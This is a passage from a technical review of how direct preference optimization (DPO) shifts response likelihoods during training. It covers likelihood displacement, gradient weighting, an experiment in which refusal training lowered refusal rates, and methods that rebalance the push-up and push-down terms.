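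The CHES score nevertheless predicted well how the likelihood of chosen responses would change. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and ran DPO separately on five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The log-likelihood of the chosen responses rose in the lowest-scoring groups and fell in the others, with larger falls at higher scores. Two other measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the inner product of their final hidden states, did not predict the falls.

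Length may account for part of this success. Hidden states in current models mostly point in similar directions. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden states of different responses were positive. If all hidden states were the same vector of length one, the score would reduce to n_w(n_l − n_w), where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses. A chosen response of 100 tokens against a rejected one of 200 would score 10,000, and swapping them would give −20,000. Razin and colleagues found that high-scoring pairs often had the longer response on the rejected side. They didn't compare the score with the difference in length alone, so their results don't show how much the hidden states add.

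### Training to refuse that reduces refusals

The consequences are easiest to judge when every response falls into one of two classes, such as refusal and compliance. Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most unsafe requests, to refuse more of them. They trained on 85% of a set of 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or compliance. Refusals were preferred to compliance, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label.

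After one epoch of DPO, the models refused less often on the very prompts they had trained on:

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

The rates on the held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, much as it had lowered the probability of "Never" in favour of "No". Training only on pairs in which both responses complied also reduced refusals, so the pairs with two refusals were not the only cause.

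Squeezing alone does not easily explain this result. The models had written all the responses themselves, so the rejected ones were not especially unlikely, and squeezing should have been mild. The similarity of the two responses explains the damage better. To check this, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores on a length-corrected version of CHES. Fewer than 20 pairs per model remained, but training on them raised the refusal rate. Training on pairs in which one source refused and another complied also avoided the problem, and it made the chosen responses more likely.

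However, Razin and colleagues used the largest learning rate that still reduced the loss, which was 50 times the rate in their UltraFeedback experiments. A lower rate might cause a smaller drop. They also trained the models only on safety pairs, which developers usually mix with many others. They don't claim that displacement is usually catastrophic, and they note that DPO has often made models better at following general instructions.

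### Does the effect persist in newer work?

Later papers still treat displacement as an unsolved problem but disagree on its cause. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses "squeezing effect" and "likelihood displacement" interchangeably. This blurs a useful distinction, because squeezing describes how a training step that lowers a response's probability changes the distribution, while displacement is an outcome that can have other causes. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists five proposed causes: similar responses, prior fine-tuning, multiple training examples, limited model capacity and squeezing. It considers similar responses the cause best supported by the evidence.

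In experiments, the removed probability doesn't always go to the same place. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single training step on one pair raised the chosen response, lowered the rejected one and left unrelated responses almost unchanged. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also gained probability, which would be benign. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked a third response that was already likely before DPO. It gained probability during training, as the paper's theory allows, but so did the chosen responses. An unwanted response can therefore gain probability without the displacement that would alert a developer.

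*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that squeezing also occurs in models that process both images and text, and attributes it to rejected responses that already have very low probability under the model. The loss on such pairs is small, but according to the paper, DPO's pair weight often doesn't do enough to shrink the gradient term that lowers the rejected response.

The most detailed recent measurements are in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, from May 2026. On Pythia-410M and Anthropic's dialogues, DPO changed the average log-likelihoods as follows, in nats:

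| Responses | Change under DPO |
|---|---|
| Chosen | −11.90 |
| Rejected | −26.35 |
| Unrelated | −27.55 |
| Likeliest token at each position | +5.85 |

Unrelated responses fell slightly more than the rejected ones, although no term in the loss acts on them. IPO caused much smaller drops in the same test, with chosen responses falling by 0.95 nats and unrelated ones by 7.82. It also produced a smaller margin, 8.48 nats against DPO's 14.45, so part of the difference may be that IPO stops widening the margin earlier.

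The four models in that study, Pythia-410M, Qwen-0.5B, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, all date from 2023 or early 2024. The effect still appeared in these recent experiments, but they don't show how strong it is in models released in 2025 and 2026. Newer models still compute their probabilities with a softmax and shared parameters, so the same mechanism can operate in them. Its strength would depend on their hidden states and on the preference pairs that developers choose.

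## What do the weight and the two terms each contribute during training?

The gradient formula describes a single step, so researchers have studied what each part contributes over a whole training run by removing or changing one part and comparing the trained models. Rafailov and colleagues ran the first such test, on the weight.

### A baseline without the weight

Their baseline raises one log-likelihood and lowers the other with constant multipliers:

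L = −log π(y_w|x) + α log π(y_l|x)

with α between 0 and 1. (They call it "unlikelihood", a name it shares with a token-level loss.) They included it in their experiments on film reviews. On Reddit posts it produced nonsense. One summary consisted of the word "girl" followed by "when" repeated over and over. They therefore left the baseline out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons.

Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the weight is important, and they blame the collapse on minimising the rejected response's likelihood without constraint. That explanation doesn't depend on the weight measuring errors in the implicit reward. DPO's weight is larger for misordered pairs, shrinks as the margin grows, and is the only part of the gradient that depends on the reference model. The baseline lacks all three properties, so its failure doesn't show which one mattered.

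The first step can't be the cause, because with α = 1 the baseline's first step differs from DPO's only by a constant factor. The difference comes later, as the margin grows. With β = 0.5, as in the Reddit experiments, a DPO pair has lost nine tenths of its initial weight at a margin of 5.9 nats, while the baseline's weight is unchanged even at 590 nats.

Other losses help narrow down the cause. *SimPO* (2024) shows in its gradient analysis that SimPO's weight doesn't involve a reference model, yet SimPO trains good chat models. So the lack of a reference model isn't enough to cause a collapse, although SimPO's division by length may help prevent one. The hinge loss gives badly misordered pairs no extra weight, yet it performed about as well as DPO in Tang and colleagues' tests. Both losses reduce the push on pairs that are already well separated.

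NPO gives a cleaner comparison because its loss uses only unwanted responses. Without a weight, it would minimise log π(y_l|x), which has no lower bound and, as Wang and colleagues note, can make the model collapse. NPO multiplies the gradient by 2σ(βΔ_l), where Δ_l is the change in the response's log-likelihood relative to the reference model. With β = 0.1, this weight is 1 at the start, 0.54 after a fall of 10 nats and 0.09 after a fall of 30. NPO has no chosen response, so its weight can't depend on whether a pair is in the wrong order. The weight only shrinks as the unwanted response becomes less likely, and NPO's designers added it to prevent the collapse.

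So the most likely reason the baseline failed is that nothing limits the term that pushes down rejected responses. Whether the extra weight on misordered pairs also helps is a separate question.

### Does extra weight on misordered pairs help?

A test of that question should keep the two score vectors and change only the number that multiplies them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *FocalPO*, came close to this. They write p = σ(βh) for the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the label, and they multiply DPO's loss −log p by p^γ, with γ = 0.05. Differentiating gives the pair weight

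β p^γ (1 − p)(1 + γ log p)

Both new factors shrink as p decreases, so misordered pairs lose influence. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained with the opposite factor, 1 − p, which gives misordered pairs more influence than DPO does. The table shows each weight relative to its value at the start of training.

| βh | DPO | Factor p^0.05 | Factor 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.91 | 1.49 | 2.47 |
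| −0.5 | 1.24 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Training with the factor 1 − p did worse than DPO, and training with p^0.05 did better. With p^0.05, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, rose from 47.5% under DPO to 49.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and from 18.6% to 20.1% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Corrected for response length, the gains were 6.5 and 1.9 points, respectively.

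However, the comparison is uneven because the factor 1 − p changes the weights much more than p^0.05 does. It also reduces the weight on well-separated pairs to nearly zero, so its poor result could come from too little training on those pairs as easily as from too much on the misordered ones.

The factor p^0.05 hardly changes the weight at moderate margins. Liu and colleagues used β = 0.01 for the Mistral model, so a margin of 50 nats gives βh = 0.5, where the relative weight differs from DPO's by about 2%. This difference seems too small to produce the gain by itself. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, roughly the size of the Mistral gain before length correction. The length-corrected gain for Llama is too large to be explained by sampling error, though variation between training runs could contribute to it.

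Liu and colleagues were responding to a finding by Angelica Chen, Sadhika Malladi and others that DPO rarely corrects pairs the model misranked before training. That misranking must refer to a score other than DPO's, presumably the raw likelihoods, because no pair is misordered in DPO's sense at the start of training. The finding therefore need not contradict the extra weight DPO puts on errors.

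A weight can also depend on information from outside the model. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained models to describe limb movements in words, and weighted each pair by the severity of the error in the rejected response. On three models, the weight alone raised the main score from 12.0 to 12.3, from 19.7 to 19.9 and from 22.7 to 23.8. Requiring a larger margin for severe errors helped more than the weight did on all three. The baseline also had a supervised term on the chosen response, so the results are weak evidence about DPO on its own.

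### What the weight does with wrong labels

If some labels are wrong, extra weight on misordered pairs can do harm. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measures the agreement between model and annotator as

m = tanh(βh/2)

which runs from −1, where the model confidently contradicts the label, to 1. Since σ(−u) = (1 − tanh(u/2))/2, DPO's pair weight is exactly β(1 − m)/2. It rises in a straight line as agreement falls, so the pairs that look most like labelling errors have the most influence.

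Suppose 20% of the labels are wrong and the model has learned the general pattern, so that correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 10 nats and mislabelled pairs have a margin of −10. With β = 0.1, the mislabelled pairs receive 40% of the total weight. If the margins grow to 30 and −30 nats, their share rises to 83%.

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to pairs on which the model agrees with the label. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) compared a fixed weight of this kind with one that a small network learned during training. On Reddit summaries with 20% wrong labels, the fixed weight reached a win rate of 55.0% and the learned one 61.6%. With 30% wrong labels, the two were about equal, at 61.5% and 61.1%. The paper concludes that the fixed weight helps in some settings but is less stable. One reason may be that the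 fixed weight can't distinguish a wrong label from a hard pair, since the model can disagree with the label in both cases.

The pairs' weights also change together during training. *LSC-DPO* (2026) treats σ(−βh) as a "learning signal" and finds that how it changes over training depends strongly on β. The average of this signal over all pairs acts somewhat like a learning rate, and only differences in the signal between pairs can steer training towards misordered ones. If a comparison of two losses doesn't control for the average, a change in training speed may therefore look like a benefit of better-chosen pairs.

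### When pushing down helped

To see what the push-down term contributes, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared training that includes it with training on the chosen responses alone. Their paper, *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, covers settings from toy problems to language models and calls the push-down term a "negative gradient".

In Tajwar and colleagues' toy problem, a response is a sequence of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100, and a known formula gives its reward. In one version the best responses are unlikely under the reference model, and in the other they are among the most likely. IPO learned better than two supervised methods without a push-down term, especially when the best responses were unlikely. One of these methods imitates only the best of several sampled responses. When Tajwar and colleagues added a push-down term to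 it and left the rest unchanged, it improved greatly in both versions and closed the gap with IPO. This is their most direct evidence that the push-down term helps, since most of their other comparisons change the whole loss. But with only one token per response, the imitation method beat IPO when the best responses were already likely.

They found a similar pattern in language models with rewards based on length. DPO clearly outperformed supervised training on the chosen responses when the reward favoured very short responses, which the reference model seldom wrote. When the reward favoured responses of average length, the two methods performed about equally. DPO also got higher scores from a separate reward model on two sets of more realistic preferences, with Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback.

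Pushing down rejected responses helps to find unlikely good ones because supervised training can only raise responses in the data, and it often raises similar bad responses too. In both realistic experiments, training on the chosen responses alone also made the rejected ones more likely. DPO opened a larger gap between the probabilities of the two.

Tajwar and colleagues also prove that the push-down term makes chosen responses likelier than positive-only training would if the average inner product of the two score vectors is zero or negative. This agrees with the one-step formula, in which the push-down term contributes −d_l⟨s_w, s_l⟩ to the chosen response. But the cosines that Chen and colleagues measured in a language model were typically positive. Where that holds, the push-down term lowers the chosen response's likelihood, and any benefit has to come from the wider margin or from the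 other responses that gain probability.

The likelihood measurements are consistent with this. In the toy problem, when the dataset had few prompts, IPO made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With more prompts, both became less likely and other responses became more likely. The same parameters have to fit more pairs in a larger dataset, so steps on different pairs interfere more.

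Dataset size alone doesn't determine whether DPO raises or lowers the chosen responses. On AlpacaFarm, DPO made both responses less likely in Pythia-1.4B. On the larger UltraFeedback dataset, it made the chosen responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely in Mistral-7B. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the Mistral result to the larger model and to pairs whose responses differ more, such as one from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Their experiment changed the model and the data together, so it can't separate these causes.

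### Which term leads to the final responses?

The comparisons so far cover only the end of training. Wang and colleagues developed a method called endpoint probing to measure what each term does during training. They first train a model to the end and generate its answers to a set of new prompts, picking the likeliest token at each position. Then they return to copies of the model saved earlier in training and test whether a small training step with each term would make those final answers more or less likely.

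Write s_e for the score vector of a final answer and c for a pair's weight. Averaged over pairs and final answers, the two probing scores are

push-up: c⟨s_e, s_w⟩

push-down: −c⟨s_e, s_l⟩

The scores of the push-up and push-down terms add up to the score of the whole DPO loss. A positive score means the term moves the model towards its final answers. If score vectors mostly have positive inner products with one another, the push-up term should have a positive score and the push-down term a negative one.

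Wang and colleagues probed Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. Both models had supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, then two epochs of DPO on UltraFeedback with β = 0.1. The in-distribution prompts came from a held-out part of UltraFeedback, and the out-of-distribution prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues.

On the out-of-distribution prompts, the push-up term at first moved the model towards its final answers and the push-down term moved it away, as expected, but the scores later swapped signs. In Qwen3-1.7B the swap came between steps 120 and 150, and it remained when the researchers sampled the final answers at random instead of always taking the most likely token. They report this reversal only on the out-of-distribution prompts and describe the pattern on the in-distribution prompts as stable.

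The cosines with the endpoint gradient also change sign, so the lengths of the gradients don't fully explain the reversal. Late in training, a step that makes the chosen responses in the data more likely makes the model's final answers to other kinds of prompts less likely. Overfitting to the chosen responses would have this effect. The squeezing effect could explain the rejected term's part in the reversal, since making a rejected response less likely can raise the probability of outputs that are already likely.

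The reversal also occurred without a fixed dataset, when Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with online DPO, in which the current model writes two responses to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. In this single run, the push-down score became positive by step 120 and the push-up score became negative at step 150. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method, the push-down term opposed the final answers at every checkpoint. The roles of the two terms therefore seem to depend on the loss, and not only on whether the model writes its own training responses.

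### Removing one term for part of training

A term that opposes the final answers may still improve them, because without it training would end somewhere else. Wang and colleagues tested this by removing each term during the phase in which it had a negative score:

| Removed term | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Push-down | From the start, tested up to step 3,000 | From the start, tested up to step 120 |
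| Push-up | From step 6,000 | From step 180 |

A judge model, GPT-5.5, compared each model's answers on AlpacaEval with those of the fine-tuned model before DPO. Both removals lowered the win rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that the opposing term acts like a regulariser, improving the result by restraining training. In this view, the push-down term keeps the model from copying the chosen responses too closely early on, and the push-up term later keeps the push-down term from damaging the model.

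Removing a term also changes other parts of the update, however. Wang and colleagues did not rescale the remaining term, so the step size changed too. The pair weight still depends on both responses, and training with only the push-up term can shrink the margin, as in the earlier example where the chosen response gained 4 units and the rejected one 5. The weight on such a pair would rise above β/2, and training would push the chosen response up harder than DPO ever does. These side effects could explain part of the lower win rate.

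Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reached broader conclusions in the first version of the paper, *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, where they presented the probing mainly as a way to tell supervised learning from reinforcement learning. They read DPO's consistently positive total score as supervised learning with stable targets, and PPO's score, which stayed near zero, as exploration. In Pythia-2.8B, the push-down term began to help at about step 3,500 and the push-up term began to oppose at about step 5,500.

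In that version, from November 2025, the researchers also tested the weight. At each checkpoint, they divided the pairs into thirds by weight and probed each third separately. Pairs with higher weights had larger gradient multipliers but did not consistently contribute more to the final answers. The researchers concluded that the weight is not a reliable reward signal and works mainly as a regulariser, because it reduces training on pairs that the model has already learned.

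This conclusion fits the evidence from the unweighted baseline, but the test behind it is weak. Early in training, all weights are close to β/2, so the division into thirds separates pairs whose weights hardly differ. Later, the top third contains the pairs on which training has made the least progress. These pairs would naturally have little influence on the model's final answers, even if learning them would have improved the model.

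The 2026 version drops the analysis by weight and concentrates on the push-down term in DPO and several other methods. It also presents its explanations more cautiously, as the most plausible account of the evidence but one that later work may revise. Both versions include the finding that both terms are useful even when they oppose the final answers.

### What a single step cannot show

Probing scores and the formulas for likelihood changes both describe one small step, not where training would end if it fully minimised the loss. The DPO loss determines only the differences between log-ratios, so its minimum can leave their levels open. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) makes this point about DPO. It adds that weighted preference optimization (WPO), which gives more weight to pairs the current model is likelier to write, changes how much each pair counts relative to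 the others but keeps the same kind of objective. Reweighting pairs therefore doesn't determine the levels either.

Suppose there are three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and two thirds of judges prefer A to B. With β = 1, the loss is smallest when the margin is log 2, which means the ratio of A's probability to B's is twice its reference value. Probabilities of 0.70, 0.21 and 0.09 achieve this, but so do 0.10, 0.03 and 0.87, which give most of the probability to C, a response no judge has seen.

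More comparisons can remove this freedom. If judges also compare B with C and split evenly, the only solution has probabilities of 0.67, 0.20 and 0.13. This agrees with a theorem by Rafailov and colleagues. Preferences determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, but because probabilities must add up to one, only one model is consistent with them. The theorem needs the reward differences between all responses, whereas a typical dataset compares only two of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt. What happens to the other responses depends on the starting model and the path of training.

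The optimiser also changes the path. The likelihood formulas assume plain gradient descent, while most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescales every parameter separately. On its first step, Adam moves each parameter by nearly the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Take a model with two parameters and the score vectors s_w = (3, 1) and s_l = (4, −3). Their difference is (−1, 4), and Adam replaces it with (−1, 1):

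| Change in log-likelihood | Plain gradient step | Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | +1 | −2 |
| Rejected | −16 | −7 |
| Margin | +17 | +5 |

The first column is in units of ηc and the second in units of η. With the same pair and the same loss, one optimiser raises the chosen response and the other lowers it. In a real run, Adam also averages gradients over earlier steps, so each step mixes terms from many batches. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe the gradient of each term, and that predicting an actual AdamW step would require the optimiser's update.

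A fading weight doesn't necessarily slow training, because Adam largely cancels any factor common to all pairs. The limit on the push-down term then works mostly by shifting influence from separated pairs to the others, and ending training depends more on the learning-rate schedule.

The score vectors also change during training. In the simplified model in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the difference between the chosen and rejected features is constant, so every step on a pair has the same direction and only the weight shrinks. In a neural network, the direction changes as the parameters do, and in Qwen3-1.7B even the sign of a term's effect reversed within 30 steps.

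Measurements at a few checkpoints can miss such changes. Wang and colleagues bound how far a probing score can drift between two checkpoints, and the bound grows with the distance the parameters travel between them. If the bound is smaller than the score, the score can't have changed sign in between. They don't show that their own checkpoints were close enough together to meet this condition.

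## Does rebalancing the two terms improve training?

If DPO makes a chosen response less likely because its push-down term is too strong, rebalancing the two terms should prevent that, and the trained model might then also write better answers. Several methods change the balance, so their results test both predictions.

### Strengthening the push-up term

The simplest change adds the supervised loss on the chosen response, multiplied by a constant α, to the DPO loss. The result is known as DPO+NLL, for negative log-likelihood. With c for DPO's pair weight βσ(−βh), the step becomes

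Δθ = η[(c + α)s_w − c s_l]

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this gradient and shows that with the common settings β = 0.1 and α = 1, the added part is at least ten times as large as DPO's own push-up term. The ratio d_w/d_l starts at 21 and never falls below 11. In the earlier example, with squared lengths of 4 and 9 and an inner product of 5, the chosen likelihood rises and the rejected one falls only at ratios from 1.25 to 1.8, so DPO+NLL with these settings would raise both. Setting α to 0.025 gives a starting ratio of 1.5, but at a margin of 10 nats the ratio has grown to 1.93, which is above that range. As in CPO, the ratio drifts because the added constant stays the same while c shrinks.

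DPOP (DPO-Positive), which Arka Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds an extra push only when the chosen response has become less likely than under the reference model. With Δ_w and Δ_l for the changes in the two log-likelihoods since the reference model, its loss is

L = −log σ(β[Δ_w − Δ_l − λ max(0, −Δ_w)])

While Δ_w is positive, this is the DPO loss. When Δ_w is negative, the bracket becomes (1 + λ)Δ_w − Δ_l, and differentiating gives

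d_w = (1 + λ)βσ(−u) and d_l = βσ(−u), with u = β[(1 + λ)Δ_w − Δ_l]

With λ = 5, the ratio jumps from 1 to 6 when the chosen response drops below its reference likelihood. For the example pair, a ratio of 1 would lower the chosen response's likelihood and a ratio of 6 would raise it, so the likelihood would end up staying close to its reference value. In a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each, Cho and colleagues similarly found that one chosen response kept almost exactly its reference probability under DPOP, and that training mainly lowered the rejected responses.

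### Limiting the push-down term

Bounded DPO, Cho and colleagues' own method, replaces the rejected response's probability in the DPO loss with a mixture:

π_mix = λπ(y_l|x) + (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x)

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ)π_ref(y_l|x), so making an unlikely response even less likely hardly reduces the loss. Cho and colleagues motivate the bound with the factor 1/π(y_l|x), which cancels in the real training step. But the mixture does change that step. Differentiating with respect to the log-likelihoods gives

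d_l = d_w · λπ(y_l|x)/π_mix, so d_w/d_l = 1 + ((1 − λ)/λ) · exp(−Δ_l)

With Bounded DPO's default λ = 0.5, the ratio is 2 at the start, 3.7 after the rejected response has lost 1 nat, and about 150 after it has lost 5. In a 200-token response, 5 nats is only 0.025 nats per token, so Bounded DPO soon turns into supervised training on the chosen response, with a weight that shrinks as that response gains likelihood. This would explain why the supervised loss fell in Cho and colleagues' experiments even though their method has no supervised term.

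For a single pair whose loss never rises, the chosen response also provably keeps at least a fraction 1 − λ of its reference probability. In a real dataset, training steps on other pairs can raise that pair's loss, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate g between 0 and 1, which the program holds constant during differentiation:

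d_w = βσ(−β(Δ_w − gΔ_l)) and d_l = g · d_w

The gate g decreases as the rejected response's tokens become less likely. One version computes g from the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With the default settings, g is 0.99 when that mean is 0.2, 0.5 when it is 0.1, and 0.08 when it is 0.05. Another version uses the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, and its g never falls below 0.44, so d_w/d_l is at most 2.3. Because g also slows the growth of the margin inside the sigmoid, the push-up term shrinks later than in DPO.

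These methods weaken the push on every rejected token equally, although many of those tokens may be fine. Yuan and colleagues found that inner products between single tokens can be small or negative even when the inner product of the two whole responses is large and positive. They suggest a sparse mask, which keeps only some tokens in the loss. *GAW-PO* keeps all tokens but gives each rejected token its own weight w_t:

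Δθ = ηc(s_w − Σ_t w_t s_l,t)

s_l,t is the gradient of token t's log-probability, and c is the pair weight computed from the weighted log-ratios. The push-down term now changes the chosen log-likelihood by −ηc Σ_t w_t⟨s_w, s_l,t⟩, so it lowers that log-likelihood least if tokens with large positive inner products get small weights.

GAW-PO sets a weight for each rejected token before training. It computes the inner product of the token's gradient with a gradient for the paired chosen response, and with the average of such gradients over the dataset. The larger of the two values is a_t, and the token's weight is w_t = σ(−a_t/max|a|), where the maximum is over the tokens of the rejected response. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. In one rejected chemistry answer, the word "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high weight where it was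 wrong.

### Setting the ratio

Yuan and colleagues also suggest normalising the gradients of each pair. Dividing each score vector by its length gives the step

Δθ = ηc(s_w/‖s_w‖ − s_l/‖s_l‖)

If ρ is the cosine between s_w and s_l, the chosen log-likelihood then changes by about ηc‖s_w‖(1 − ρ) and the rejected one by about −ηc‖s_l‖(1 − ρ). Whenever ρ is below 1, a small enough step therefore raises the chosen log-likelihood and lowers the rejected one.

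Reward calibration, from Chen and colleagues, produces the same ratio, d_w/d_l = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖, which is the centre of the disentanglement band. It works as a wrapper around an existing loss. At each training step, the program does the following:

1. It computes both log-likelihoods and the loss's own coefficients, and takes their ratio r = d_w/d_l.
2. It estimates ‖s_w‖ and ‖s_l‖ from the gradients of the output layer alone, or of the last adapter layers if training changes only small added adapters. On Mistral-7B, the output layer gave nearly the same band as the full gradients.
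3. It sets the target r* = ‖s_l‖/‖s_w‖ and computes κ = √(r*/r). Single pairs give noisy estimates, so it smooths log r and log r* with moving averages.
4. It replaces log π(y_w|x) with κ log π(y_w|x) + (1 − κ) sg[log π(y_w|x)], where sg marks a value that it holds constant during differentiation. It does the same for the rejected response with 1/κ in place of κ.
5. It computes the loss from these expressions and takes an ordinary optimiser step.

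The two parts in the fourth step add up to the original log-likelihood, so the loss keeps the same value. Only the first part has a gradient, so the coefficients become κd_w and d_l/κ, and their ratio is κ²r = r*.

For the example pair under DPO, r is 1, r* is 1.5 and κ is 1.22. The chosen response now gains 0.8 units instead of losing 1, and the rejected one loses 1.2 instead of 4. Separation improves, but the margin grows by 2 units instead of 3. Because of the smoothing, each pair gets a ratio that suits recent pairs on average, so an unusual pair can still fall outside its own band.

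AdaDPO, from Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaDPO*, uses a different target. It equalises the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' probability ratios π/π_ref, which requires d_w/d_l = exp(h) and ignores the lengths of the score vectors. At a margin of 10 nats that ratio would be 22,000. The version in their main experiments averages over tokens and caps the result:

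d_w/d_l = min(2, exp(Δ_w/n_w − Δ_l/n_l))

For two 200-token responses with a margin of 10 nats, the ratio is only 1.05. If the chosen response has lost more log-probability per token than the rejected one, the ratio drops below 1 and AdaDPO weakens the term that raises the chosen response.

The table compares the methods on the pair from earlier sections, whose chosen response has lost 2 nats and whose rejected response has lost 12. It uses β = 0.1, 200-token responses and, for reward calibration, a target ratio of 1.5.

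| Method | d_w | d_l | d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.027 | 0.027 | 1 |
| DPO+NLL, α = 1 | 1.027 | 0.027 | 38 |
| DPOP, λ = 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Bounded DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.053 | 0.0000003 | about 160,000 |
| Gradient-Gated DPO, g = 0.44 | 0.042 | 0.018 | 2.3 |
| AdaDPO | 0.028 | 0.027 | 1.05 |
| DPO with reward calibration | 0.033 | 0.022 | 1.5 |

DPOP is meant to protect the chosen response, but it also nearly doubles the push-down coefficient. Its penalty lowers the argument of the sigmoid, which raises both coefficients.

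### Large gains where plain DPO fails

Chen and colleagues applied reward calibration to seven losses. They trained on UltraFeedback and averaged the scores from six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Five of the losses are shown here:

| Loss | Mistral-7B, plain | Mistral-7B, calibrated | Qwen2.5-7B, plain | Qwen2.5-7B, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.26 | 36.44 | 44.80 | 45.28 |
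| DDRO | 16.53 | 36.34 | 45.25 | 45.20 |
| SimPO | 36.36 | 36.37 | 45.52 | 45.78 |
| CPO | 35.86 | 36.25 | 45.30 | 45.31 |
| DIL-BCE | 36.39 | 36.34 | 43.72 | 45.05 |

Calibration raised DPO's score by 12 points on Mistral-7B, but only to the level that SimPO reached without it. The plain DPO run did about as well as guessing, with 11.66% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, and 22.70% on ARC, where most have four. The plain DDRO run had exactly the same scores on MMLU-Pro, ARC and BIG-Bench Hard, so both models may have collapsed into giving the same fixed answers.

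Yet the plain DPO model solved 37.60% of the GSM8K problems, close to the calibrated model's 38.21%. A collapsed model couldn't do that, so an error in the evaluation may have caused some of the low scores. On the three benchmarks where the plain DPO model scored normally, calibration raised the average by only 0.2 points.

On Qwen2.5-7B, DPO gained 0.48 points. The standard errors Chen and colleagues report for the six scores imply an uncertainty of about 0.8 points in each average, which is larger than this gain. DIL-BCE gained the most on this model, although it stayed inside the band without calibration in their likelihood experiments.

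The results on Pythia-2.8B are better evidence for calibration. DPO's average over four benchmarks rose from 26.91 to between 28.43 and 28.95, depending on the amount of smoothing. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge model DeepSeek V3.2 preferred the calibrated DPO model's answers to the baseline's in 70.56% of comparisons. The figure for DIL-BCE was 51.43%. But Chen and colleagues trained each model with the same learning rate for all losses, and the rate for Pythia-2.8B was over 300 times the rate for Mistral-7B. If that rate was too high for plain DPO, a lower one might have closed much of the gap.

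*GAW-PO* directly tests this kind of sensitivity. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and averaged the scores from 11 benchmarks. With β = 0.1, GAW-PO scored 41.99 and DPO 41.02, but GAW-PO used five times DPO's learning rate. When both used the higher rate, they performed similarly at larger values of β. DPO did best around β = 0.02, and at β = 0.002 the model trained with it lost almost all its ability. GAW-PO scored 47.82 at β = 0.002, above DPO's best score in the sweep over β.

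Two control runs at β = 0.002 show where that stability came from:

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average | HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|
| From gradients (GAW-PO) | 47.82 | 75.35 |
| 0.489 for every token | 45.73 | 62.40 |
| Random between 0 and 1 | 44.46 | 53.88 |

Multiplying every rejected token's contribution by 0.489 sets d_w/d_l to about 2, and this alone prevented most of the collapse. Choosing the weights token by token added 2.1 points, more than half from HumanEval+. The uniform weighting is the clearest evidence that rebalancing helps, because it changes nothing else about the loss. However, the evidence comes from a single model and dataset, at a β far below the usual 0.1.

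### Small gains where plain DPO works

Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues compared AdaDPO with DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and UltraFeedback, using 16 combinations of learning rate and β for each method. AdaDPO's best length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.3%, against 46.4% for DPO. The standard error on the uncorrected rates was 1.8 points. AdaDPO had a higher length-corrected rate than DPO in 13 of the 16 combinations, but a higher uncorrected rate in only 9. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult queries, DPO scored higher, with 42.9% against 41.5%, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

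Strengthening the term that raises chosen responses improved results only up to a point. With β = 0.01, raising AdaDPO's cap on the ratio from 2 to 2.5 lowered the corrected win rate from 44.2% to 40.5%, and a cap of 10 lowered it to 34.9%. Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues call the method robust for caps from 1.5 to 2.5, but the 3.7-point drop between 2 and 2.5 is about twice the method's best gain over DPO.

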